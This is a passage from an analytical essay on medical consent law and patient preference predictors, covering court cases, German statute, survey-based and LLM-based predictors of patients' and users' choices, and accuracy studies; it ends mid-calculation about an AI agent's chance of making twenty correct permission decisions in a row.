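Judges have often said that such a patient gives implied consent. Robins thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act without any consent, and the textbook takes the same view. On either view, the doctor must have no reason to think that the patient would refuse. Malette's card gave Shulman such a reason, and Robins wrote that he could not have been held liable without the card. The second edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, has a similar exception. It applies when an emergency makes it necessary, or apparently necessary, to act before anyone can obtain consent, and the actor has no reason to believe that the person would decline.

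A correct prediction therefore has some legal effect, but only when the patient can't answer. Even then, under the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the doctor should try to get a relative's consent if there is time. *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making* (Pope, 2025) describes the current American position in much the same way. Doctors may presume consent when the decision can't wait, the patient lacks capacity and no authorized surrogate is immediately available. Otherwise they must obtain it.

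The judges in Mohr's case also said that a surgeon who unexpectedly finds a danger to the patient's life or health during an operation she agreed to may treat it without stopping to ask. This didn't help Williams, because he found the trouble by examining her other ear after deciding that the agreed operation was unnecessary. Other courts were more lenient. In a 1912 New Jersey case, available from Counsel Stack, the judges accepted the rule in Mohr's case as the correct common-law rule but held that anaesthesia had changed how it applied. A surgeon can't ask an unconscious patient, so somebody has to decide whether to go on or to wake her and perhaps operate again later. Helen was awake, so the reason for this exception doesn't apply to her.

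The third edition of the *Restatement* goes further and recognizes presumed consent outside emergencies. The actor must have no reason to believe that the other person would have refused if asked, and prevailing social norms must justify acting without asking. Someone who taps a stranger on the shoulder to return a dropped glove can rely on presumed consent, even though the stranger is awake and could have been asked. The dermatologist meets the first condition as well as anyone could but fails the second, because medical norms require a doctor to ask an awake patient before cutting her. Under this rule, a correct prediction is necessary but never enough, and most everyday cases depend on whether people in that setting normally ask.

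### When the patient would have agreed anyway

In one kind of case, "the patient would have agreed" is a complete defence. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had severe pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra. Canterbury raised no objection and didn't ask what the operation involved. Spence didn't mention the roughly 1% risk of paralysis, because he thought it might frighten patients out of surgery they needed. He told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. A few hours later he was paralysed below the waist, and he still needed crutches nine years later.

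The appeal judges ordered a new trial. They held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant when deciding about the treatment. But a doctor who fails to do so is liable only if the risk materializes and the patient shows that disclosure would have led to a decision against the treatment. A patient who would have gone ahead anyway, they wrote, "obviously has no complaint".

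This is consistent with Mohr's case because the two claims concern different things. Canterbury sued for negligence, which compensates people for harm caused by someone's carelessness. If he would have had the operation even after hearing about the risk, Spence's silence made no difference to what happened to him. Mohr's claim was for battery, in which the surgeon's act itself violates the patient's right, so the court doesn't need to ask what would have happened otherwise. Canterbury had also accepted an operation on his back, though without knowing enough about it. The defence makes up for information missing from a decision he did make, whereas Helen made no decision about her second mole.

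The boundary between battery and negligence has shifted. The judges in Canterbury's case said that consent given without the necessary information doesn't authorize an operation, which suggests that he could also have sued for battery. That claim would have been too late, because he sued about two years after coming of age and the limit was one year for battery and three for negligence. Robins, too, wrote that a doctor who operates without giving his patient the necessary information is liable in battery. If every failure to inform counted as a battery, the defence that the patient would have agreed would be much less useful.

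The judges also had to choose how to establish what Canterbury would have decided. They didn't want to rely on a patient's own testimony, since he would be guessing after the risk had already ruined his health, so they asked what a prudent person in his position would have done if suitably informed. This makes trials easier, but it can go against the patient's actual wishes. Someone who would have refused surgery for reasons that a prudent person wouldn't share may lose his case, although the same judges said that patients are free to decide for any reason that appeals to them. The test has moved from what he would have consented to towards what he had good reason to consent to. Enoch's Transitivity Argument uses this shift, because once the good reasons settle the matter, the patient's own hypothetical consent seems unnecessary.

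### German law

German law treats an operation as bodily injury even when the surgeon performs it properly, so the surgeon needs a justification, usually consent. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in its 1957 myoma judgment. A surgeon had told a woman that she needed an operation to remove a growth on her womb. During the operation he found that he could remove the growth only by taking out the womb, so he did. A lower court acquitted him of negligently injuring her, but the Federal Court set the acquittal aside because he should have foreseen the possibility and discussed it with her beforehand. The judges reasoned that even someone with a life-threatening illness may have respectable reasons for refusing the only operation that would cure it, and that nobody else may judge when a person ought to sacrifice part of their body for their health.

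Later courts have built on that judgment. HRR-Strafrecht, an online collection of German criminal cases, includes one in which doctors sterilized a woman during an operation because they feared that another pregnancy might rupture her womb and kill her and the child. She had wanted three children in all and had not agreed to the sterilization. The judges cited the 1957 judgment and classed the sterilization as bodily injury. The danger lay in a future pregnancy, so the doctors had plenty of time to ask her. In another HRR-Strafrecht case, a surgeon knowingly went against a patient's stated wishes for what he called medical good sense. According to the judgment, he could have ended the operation, let her wake up, told her that the tumour on her right ovary was benign, and explained why it made sense to remove the left ovary too and how this might leave her infertile.

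The rules are now in the German Civil Code, where the legislature largely wrote down what the highest courts had already decided (Petraschke 2025, *Ärztliche Aufklärungs- und Einwilligungsformulare*). Section 630d requires doctors to obtain a patient's consent before treatment (*German Civil Code*, Gesetze im Internet). When treatment can't be put off and the doctor can't get consent in time, he may go ahead if this accords with the patient's presumed will.

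The presumed will is meant to be that of the particular patient, not of a prudent person as in Canterbury's case. Jura Online, a study site for law students, explains that the doctor has to find out and respect the patient's own interests, wishes and values, and can't presume a different will if she has already said no. Whether he was entitled to presume her consent depends on what he could have known when he acted. A careful doctor who guesses wrong in an emergency has therefore done nothing unlawful, even if the patient objects afterwards, and one who should have asked can't rely on her approval afterwards. Teaching notes from the University of Bonn describe the presumed will as a normative construct, which the patient's real will may contradict.

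Section 630h provides a separate defence of hypothetical consent. A doctor who failed to inform his patient properly may argue that she would have agreed anyway. This resembles the rule in Canterbury's case, but the doctor bears the burden of proof instead of the patient. German courts also let her defeat the argument by plausibly explaining that the missing information would have left her genuinely torn, so she doesn't have to show that a prudent person would have refused. The section's wording covers patients who were poorly informed but doesn't mention patients whom nobody asked. If courts allowed the defence in Helen's case, they would come close to accepting a correct prediction as a replacement for consent.

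Tom might do better than the dermatologist under German criminal law. According to the Bonn notes, someone may presume a person's consent to an interference with what belongs to them if it serves that person's interests, as in emergency surgery, or if it evidently doesn't affect them. The second ground suits minor matters in which the owner plainly doesn't care whether anyone asks, so Tom could use it if he had good reason to think Nora felt that way. He would have to predict both that she would say yes and that she doesn't mind being bypassed.

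## Patients who can no longer be asked

The law gives a correct prediction the most weight when the patient can't answer, which is common in hospitals. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adult inpatients lacked the capacity to make important decisions when they faced them. Some of these patients recover capacity in a day or two, and the decision can often wait, but others never do, and somebody has to decide for them.

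Suppose Ivor, who is 81, has advanced dementia and failing kidneys. Dialysis might give him another year, but he would spend three mornings a week attached to a machine that frightens him. Neither option is clearly better medically, and he can't understand the question, so his daughter Lena has to decide.

Doctors and relatives usually work down a ranking of standards. They start with any instructions the patient gave while competent, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating how someone wants to be treated, or who should decide for them, if they lose capacity. If the patient left no instructions, they use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have, based on his or her values, past choices and remarks about related matters. If nobody knows enough about the patient for that, they do what is best for the patient.

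*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided if he had capacity and the claim that others ought to decide the same way. Relatives get the question wrong in about a third of the hypothetical cases researchers have tested, and many find it distressing to have to answer it. Software might do better. But a correct answer doesn't explain why anyone should act on it, and philosophers disagree about whether doing so respects the patient's autonomy or benefits him in some other way.

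### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor built from surveys. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would ask many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would link these characteristics to treatment preferences, and could then estimate how likely someone like Ivor would be to refuse dialysis. Doctors might use the estimate only as a starting point for talking to Lena, follow it unless she objected, or follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted Ivor's values.

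In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version based on the individual patient. Developers would take a language model trained on general text and train it further on material by or about Ivor, such as his emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. His doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what he would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team hasn't finished a prototype, but two critics of the proposal have helped build a similar tool, which did about as well as relatives usually do.

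### Facts about other people

The personalized version is partly a response to criticism of the original. If a model predicts that Ivor would refuse dialysis, and bases this on his being a widowed, retired farmer, facts about other widowed farmers seem to settle what happens to him. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares this with what lawyers call naked statistical evidence. If a blue bus runs someone over, and one company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in town, many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that percentage alone, because it has nothing to do with how the company's drivers behaved.

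But courts have a default, which is that the company doesn't pay if the evidence against it isn't good enough. Ivor's doctors have no such neutral outcome, since he will either have dialysis or not. If all they know is that 70 per cent of similar men would refuse, ignoring the figure would leave them with worse grounds for deciding. They can use it without believing that his background fixed his wishes, or that he couldn't have disagreed with other farmers.

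Stephen John objects that some facts are the wrong basis for a decision even if they help to predict it. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, gives the example of a religious man who would want a predictor to consider his religion but not his ethnicity. Mainz is replying to Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who defended the predictor against six objections based on autonomy, including John's. One defence is that a predictor uses the man's ethnicity as evidence of what he wants, not as a reason to treat him in a particular way. Lena might likewise guess her father's wishes from the newspaper he used to read, without thinking that reading it is a reason to refuse dialysis.

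This defence is less convincing if the man would object even to that. Suppose the prediction is more accurate when it uses his ethnicity. Leaving his ethnicity out follows his wishes about how others should decide for him, but makes it more likely that he gets a treatment he wouldn't have wanted.

### Wishes about how others decide

Mainz calls such wishes second-order preferences, and his objection covers all of them. In his main example, Adam hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say if he ever loses capacity. He then has a severe brain haemorrhage. He would have wanted to come off life support but never told anyone. His mother guesses this correctly, while all his other relatives believe he would want to stay on it. If the family excludes her, as he wished, he stays on life support even though he would have wanted to come off it.

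Adam's case is weaker evidence against the predictor than Mainz suggests. Adam wanted to come off life support and wanted his mother to have no say in the decision. If doctors followed a correct prediction, he would get both. His wishes would conflict only if he also objected to the use of software, as some people do. In one survey that Mainz cites, about 15 per cent of patients didn't want anyone to use the predictor.

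Mainz argues that using the predictor by default for those patients may violate their autonomy as much as choosing a treatment without regard to what they would have wanted. Doctors could try to predict who would object, but the best way to do that may be to use the predictor, and patients might object to that use as well. Mainz admits that people may care less about these further questions, so the regress need not be infinite. Doctors could avoid the regress by doing what is best for patients without predicting their wishes, but they would then be ignoring their wishes about treatment too. Mainz would keep the predictor and look for better ways to take account of what patients think of it.

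The dermatologist in the central case could run into the same regress with Agnes, who doesn't mind who decides about her moles. He has predicted that she doesn't mind, but he may not know whether she would mind his relying on that prediction. He can settle this by asking her, even if she might find it a nuisance, but nobody can ask Adam.

### Which sense of autonomy

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthetists and internists, suggests that doctors may disagree about predictors because they mean different things by autonomy. If they mean sovereignty, a predictor seems futile because it doesn't help the patient understand his options, weigh them and decide. Decisions by relatives ought to seem futile to these doctors for the same reason. If they mean authenticity, in the sense that decisions fit the patient's preferences,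 a more accurate predictor can help. These meanings correspond roughly to Enoch's sovereignty and non-alienation, and the bioethicist Ben Schwan has also used them to discuss the predictor. According to Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, the philosopher Brudney thinks authenticity is what matters for these patients, since they can't exercise agency.

Schwan also asks whether a personalized predictor should identify the choice the patient would have made or the choice that best fits his values. In their 2026 review, Earp and colleagues prefer the choice that fits his values. If a patient would have refused a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles, they don't think his fear should stop doctors from giving him one now. Enoch's judgment about the Unconscious Anxious Patient supports them. But a tool designed this way doesn't predict consent, so if doctors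 used it on someone awake and afraid of needles, it would recommend a treatment she was refusing.

### The placebo argument

In *It is not about autonomy* (2024), the bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that even a perfectly accurate predictor could not respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost it. Supporters of the predictor usually reason that deciding as the patient would have decided respects the patient's autonomy, and that a predictor helps to find out what that decision would have been. Annoni objects that respecting someone's autonomy is more than giving them the "right" treatment. He also thinks that extending autonomy beyond the decisions people make for themselves causes trouble for ordinary medicine.

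He illustrates the trouble with a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. As Huang and Cong (2025), in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, describe the example, a doctor deceives a patient into taking a placebo, and its effects are in line with what the patient wants. The doctor still hasn't respected the patient's autonomy. The argument can be set out in four steps:

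1. If giving an incapacitated patient what he would have chosen respects his autonomy, then giving a competent patient what she would have chosen respects hers.
2. A doctor who correctly predicts that a competent patient would prefer a placebo could therefore give her one secretly and still respect her autonomy.
3. Giving her a placebo secretly does not respect her autonomy.
4. So giving an incapacitated patient what he would have chosen does not respect his autonomy either.

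Supporters of substituted judgment therefore have to accept the secret placebo, which few want to do, or explain why competent patients are different. They could also give up the appeal to autonomy, as Annoni does. He still thinks Lena might have good reasons to use a predictor, because it could honour her father's identity and make the decision less of a burden to her.

The example is weak partly because the doctor deceives the patient. Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, argues that prescribing a placebo can involve a different kind of deception from the kinds that undermine autonomy, which would cast doubt on step 3. Even if Pugh is wrong, the doctor's mistake may have been deceiving the patient rather than acting without asking her.

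Helen's case avoids this problem, because the dermatologist told no lies and the treatment was real. If Lena respects Ivor's autonomy by giving him what he would have chosen, then the dermatologist seems to have respected Helen's by removing her second mole. Anyone who thinks he didn't has to explain how Helen differs from Ivor.

### Why a competent person's choice might come first

In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that respecting autonomy involves different things in different circumstances. If a patient is competent, her current choices have "clear priority", and deceiving her undermines those choices no matter how well the result fits her values. If she can no longer choose, doctors should look to her advance directive and then to her values and preferences. On this view, respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and following Ivor's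 values respects him more than relying only on other people's judgment of his interests. They add that if only explicit and specific consent counted, treating unconscious emergency patients and renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions would also violate autonomy.

The principle that current choices take priority over predictions applies only when a patient has made a choice. Helen hadn't decided anything about her second mole, and the placebo patient hadn't decided anything about the placebo. To condemn either doctor, Earp and colleagues need the further claim that a competent patient must have the *opportunity* to choose, which is the claim at issue in the central case.

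The idea that respect comes in degrees gives part of an explanation. A man too ill to travel to his brother's wedding does well to send a letter, but a letter isn't enough from a man who lives across the street from the church. Similarly, a prediction may be the best anyone can do for Ivor, but the dermatologist could have done better for Helen.

This still assumes that asking is better even when the prediction is correct. Mill's point that people know their own interests best can't justify that assumption, because his point weakens as predictors improve. But Huang and Cong note that the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think taking part in a decision also has value in itself. If the dermatologist's prediction were certain to be right, that value would be his only reason to ask Helen.

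Earp and colleagues can appeal to this value, since they agree that respecting autonomy is more than satisfying preferences. But they assert in their reply that current choices take priority without using this value to explain why. If they used it, they would have to concede something to Annoni, because Ivor can't take part in the decision, even with a predictor. Using one might respect the values he once chose to live by, but it wouldn't respect him in the way that asking Helen would have respected her.

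Annoni (2025) answered his critics in *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement*. According to Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, he requires that the patient have expressed the preferences directly "through some specific act of self‐determination". An advance directive meets this condition, but a prediction from old emails doesn't. Treating an unconscious emergency patient doesn't meet it either, but Annoni can justify that on other grounds, such as necessity, which Justice Robins appealed to. Broström and Johansson also question whether substituted judgment protects a right to self-determination that the patient can no longer exercise.

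Both sides think the dermatologist should have asked Helen, but they would describe his failure differently. One side holds that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, so he respected hers more than a colleague who never considered her wishes would have. The other holds that it requires an act of self-determination by the patient, so neither doctor respected her autonomy, and the dermatologist did better only in some other way, such as by honouring who she is. The first view seems closer to how most people would compare the two doctors, but makes it harder to say exactly what Helen was denied.

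### Reading what the patient wrote

Marchegiani argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary when a patient's messages contain relevant evidence and unhelpful when they don't. She imagines a patient, Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. If Alice messaged a close friend a month ago that she couldn't think of anything worse than being paralysed like that, her family can read it. They would also see when she wrote it and what prompted it, details that disappear when developers use the message to train a model.

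If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a fluent answer, perhaps in her style, but based on patterns in other people's writing. The case is harder if she wrote for years, as a churchgoer, that withdrawing life support is wrong, and only recently confided to a friend that she had doubts. The model will tend to repeat the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that shows the family Alice's own statements on both sides, with dates and links to the originals. This tool would expose more of her private life, and her family would still have to weigh the evidence.

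Her argument is less persuasive when many small pieces of evidence matter only in combination. Ivor may never have mentioned dialysis, but he might have stopped a treatment because he hated the clinic, turned down a hip operation and told several people that he wanted to die at home. A search might find some of this evidence, but a good model might be better at inferring his wishes from the combination. Marchegiani accepts that experiments are needed to determine how accurate such models are, though she thinks they would have to do significantly better than her search tool to make up for being less transparent. In their 2026 review, Earp and colleagues suggest that a model could also cite the email behind its prediction and let people judge its relevance.

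Both tools would need Ivor's private messages. Earp and colleagues think people should ideally give permission before they lose capacity. Otherwise, they think a relative could give it or developers could use only public material. But anyone who could have asked Ivor for permission to use his emails could also have asked him about dialysis.

### Recording wishes in advance

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful when a patient has left no guidance, but argue that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people leave some. A directive is better evidence than a prediction because it records a preference the person actually formed. Funer and Hempeler also quote Buchanan and Brock's remark that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that a person who writes one is making a decision as well as giving others evidence of what she would decide.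 Malette, for example, used her card to refuse blood. If the card had only been evidence of her wishes, a sufficiently accurate predictor could have replaced it.

However, many people never write a directive, and those who do often write one too vague to settle the decision at hand. Earp and colleagues note that decades of campaigns have done little to change this. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get care that matches their goals. Directives can also go out of date, while a model could learn from what someone wrote last month. Even Malette's card might not have been binding if there had been real evidence that it no longer reflected her wishes.

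Both groups see some promise in combining the two approaches. A predictor could draft a directive while the person is still competent, and she could correct and approve it. The software would then help to ask her, as an agent does when it proposes a batch of permissions for its user to approve. Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools might steer people towards particular treatments or ways of describing their values. A patient who approves a draft without reading it has also hardly made a decision, like Scanlon's hurried user who clicks "Agree".

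### People who can still be asked

A person can also authorize a prediction in advance. At seventy, Ivor could have signed a directive telling his doctors to follow a predictor trained on his emails if Lena didn't know what he would want. Earp and colleagues think using the predictor should be the default when a patient is known to have wanted it. This would partly meet Annoni's condition, because Ivor would have decided how others should choose for him, though not what they should choose. It would also stop Mainz's regress, since nobody would need to predict whether he objected to predictors.

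Helen could have done much the same before the local anaesthetic by saying, "Take off anything else you think I'd want gone." The dermatologist would then have had her permission to rely on his prediction, even though she knew nothing about the second mole. If he was unsure whether she would want to give such general permission, he could have asked her.

A hospital might show that its predictor is right about what patients like Ivor want more often than their children are. That would be a good reason to use it for those patients, but not a good reason to stop asking patients like Helen.

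## How accurately people's choices can be predicted

Ivor's hospital would have to compare its predictor's guesses with his children's, and researchers have begun making such comparisons. They have also measured how well software predicts which data people will share, how they choose between gambles and how they answer surveys. These studies test the claim to knowledge in the defence "I knew she would agree", but they can't show whether that knowledge permits anyone to act.

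### Relatives' guesses

To test how well relatives predict a patient's choices, researchers usually ask a competent person which treatments he would want in an imagined situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and then separately ask his relative to guess his answers. Accuracy is the share of guesses that match. Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covering 151 imagined situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Surrogates guessed right 68 per cent of the time. Those chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

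Agreement rates vary widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of similar research, gives rates from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. It also lists studies in which talking did help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were on average 29 per cent more accurate. In another study, surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about his values guessed better than those who hadn't. Whether conversation helps is therefore less settled than the 2006 review suggests.

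Relatives may do worse in a real hospital. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, point out that surrogates there must absorb medical facts while frightened or grieving. This is hard to check because the patient can't answer, and Earp and colleagues add that even a patient who recovers may not say what he would have said before he fell ill. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions from older evidence with what these people say shortly before they lose it. The central case is much easier to study, since the dermatologist could write down his guess and ask Helen a moment later.

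### How much comes from knowing the person

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler also asked whether surrogates do better than someone who knows only what most people want. They used American opinion surveys to draw up a simple rule based only on the patient's medical condition. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that he will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that he doesn't. Many of the imagined situations gave no figures, so the researchers applied the rule according to whether the description sounded hopeful. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these situations were easier to predict.

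When most people want the same thing, a high score takes very little knowledge of anyone. Another paper titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, this one about strokes, shows how little. Its surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 per cent of the time overall. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and 195 of 200 patients wanted the drug. Surrogates guessed right in 96 per cent of cases. But they also said yes for 195 patients, so they would have agreed about 95.1 per cent of the time if the researchers had paired them with strangers. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

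κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Five patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates identified one of them. In a second scenario, 19 patients preferred a procedure to remove the clot, and surrogates identified two. A doctor who assumed that all patients shared the majority's preference would be wrong about these patients, and most of their relatives were wrong about them too.

People's similarity also helps software predict their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent with no information about a person matched 65 per cent of that person's choices about risk. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked Americans and the language model GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, although the model had no information about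 the individuals. An accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor captures someone's individual preferences unless it is reported with the score of a predictor that has no information about that person.

### Software and treatment choices

Starke and Jox, two critics of the personalized patient preference predictor, helped to build a simpler one with machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), their team used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. One model used only demographic facts, a second used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups.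 The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. But the models predicted the answer to only one yes-or-no question, and someone who always guessed the more popular answer would be right at least half the time.

The project page by Earp's colleagues in Singapore, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports that participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7 per cent of the time, well above 70.6 per cent. The system also helps users work out what matters to them, so its suggestions may have persuaded some of them.

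In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial cancer patients generated from real patients' answers. Each artificial patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With only five answers, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. It did best when the two treatments were clearly different, so its mistakes were more common in close decisions, where a wrong guess usually matters less to the patient.

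The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) used 605 artificial kidney patients, each of whom chose six times between two donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted a patient's remaining choice correctly 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. Its stated confidence rose from about 76 to 79 out of 100, so on average its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. This would help a doctor decide when to ask a patient only if GPT-4 was also less confident in the cases it got wrong. Artificial patients are easier to predict than Helen would be, because a statistical formula produces their choices.

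How accurately a model predicts someone's choices depends on what evidence it has and how well it uses that evidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict people's moral judgments about who should receive a donated kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's answers hardly improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 answers got about 82 per cent right, so the answers contained useful information. *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that an AI agent predicts people's choices better from their past choices than from their description of what they want. This is slight evidence against having people write down their preferences and leave the rest to software.

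### Permissions for AI agents

The study closest to the central case concerns people who can still answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it which of their data it could share for tasks such as booking a flight. For each item, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for this time only, in which case the assistant would ask again next time. The researchers built a predictor that combined each person's earlier decisions with those of similar people.

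The predictor was right about 85.1 per cent of 7,563 sharing decisions made by 181 participants. Participants had allowed sharing in 5,244 of these decisions, so a program that always said yes would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right only 66.9 per cent of the time. With their decisions from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent. When it answered only where it was most confident, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time, but it left about three quarters of the requests for the user to decide. That accuracy may be good enough for sharing someone's taste in films. In the asking model, which uses invented figures, the dermatologist had to be right more than 99.6 per cent of the time before skipping the question made sense.

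The test also left out every decision in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again. When the task needed the data, participants chose "always" about 34 per cent of the time and "never" about 11 per cent, so more than half of their answers applied to one occasion only. The 85.1 per cent figure therefore covers only choices that people were willing to settle in advance. Like Joan, who wanted to decide about her own mole, participants often wanted to make the decision themselves, which even a correct prediction of "yes" would not let them do.

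Accuracy also varied greatly from person to person, from 97.6 per cent for the fifth of users with the most accurate predictions to 69.7 per cent for the fifth with the least accurate. The least predictable group had made fewer earlier decisions for the predictor to learn from, and their willingness to share varied more from one area of life to another. The predictor was right 49 per cent of the time about one participant, who freely shared data about travel, health and the home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. Those preferences are coherent, and many careful people would share them. Wu and colleagues found that the participants whose decisions varied most within a single area, such as refusing to share a bank account number but allowing savings goals, all rated privacy as very important. Some of the people who are hardest to predict may therefore be those who consider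 each request most carefully.

### Simulating a whole person

The most ambitious predictors try to imitate a person across many subjects. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in the role of each person. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, it isn't a raw rate of agreement.

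The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), reports that people gave the same answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 79.5 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later. Simulations based on interviews matched people's answers 69.4 per cent of the time, and simulations based on both interviews and other survey answers matched them 72.8 per cent of the time. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a scaled score of about 92 per cent, but these simulations were still wrong on more than one question in four. A conventional statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, was right 72.6 per cent of the time.

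*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, an earlier version of the work, compared these simulations with ones given only demographic details such as a person's age, race and politics. The latter were more accurate for some racial and ideological groups than for others. Adding information about the individual reduced this unfairness but did not remove it.

A similar collection of simulated people, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports its accuracy as about 72 per cent raw and 88 per cent scaled. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used it to recreate 12 behavioural studies. The simulated people reproduced average results but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. This is possible because, as Wang and colleagues explain,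 randomly shuffling simulated answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged, but each answer would then be uninformative about the person it was attached to.

Other recent tests had similar results. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers and had simulated versions of them judge new product ideas. The simulated ratings were distributed much like the real ones, but the simulations did not match the individuals they were based on. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models' predictions of personality scores are often close to the population average. This keeps their average error low but makes them least useful for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. A dermatologist using such a tool would know much more about what patients want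 in general than about what Helen wants.

### How far people agree with themselves

Researchers scale accuracy to avoid penalising a predictor for a person's own changes of mind. If someone answers a question differently two weeks later, no single prediction could have matched both answers. Her consistency is a rough guide to how accurately anyone could predict her answers, but a predictor can exceed it. Suppose Helen would agree to a mole removal on nine days out of ten, for no discernible reason. Two of her answers would match 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but someone who always predicted yes would be right 90 per cent of the time. That predictor's scaled score would be about 110 per cent (90 ÷ 82).

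Scaling is a sensible way to compare predictors, but it can mislead someone who is deciding whether to ask. On the tenth day Helen would say no, and it doesn't help her that she would probably have said yes the day before. If the dermatologist asks her, he learns her answer for that day.

Seriously ill patients often change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Studies with more rounds of questions found more change, and among the better studies, each additional round was associated with about seven more patients in every hundred changing their minds. Some of this may be noise, since the review counted any change at all. But changes were also associated with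 patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis, which are good reasons to want something different.

Some wishes are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and measured how important various aims were to them. At least 80 per cent gave stable answers about comfort, independence and staying out of hospital, but only 61 per cent did about extending life. That is the wish that matters most for Ivor's dialysis, and a predictor would have the most trouble with it. A model trained on everything he said until last spring might be wrong about what he wants now, even if it described him perfectly as he was then.

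### Many decisions in a row

Even a very accurate predictor will make mistakes if it makes enough decisions. Suppose an AI agent is right 95 per cent of the time about what its user would allow, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it gets twenty decisions right in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

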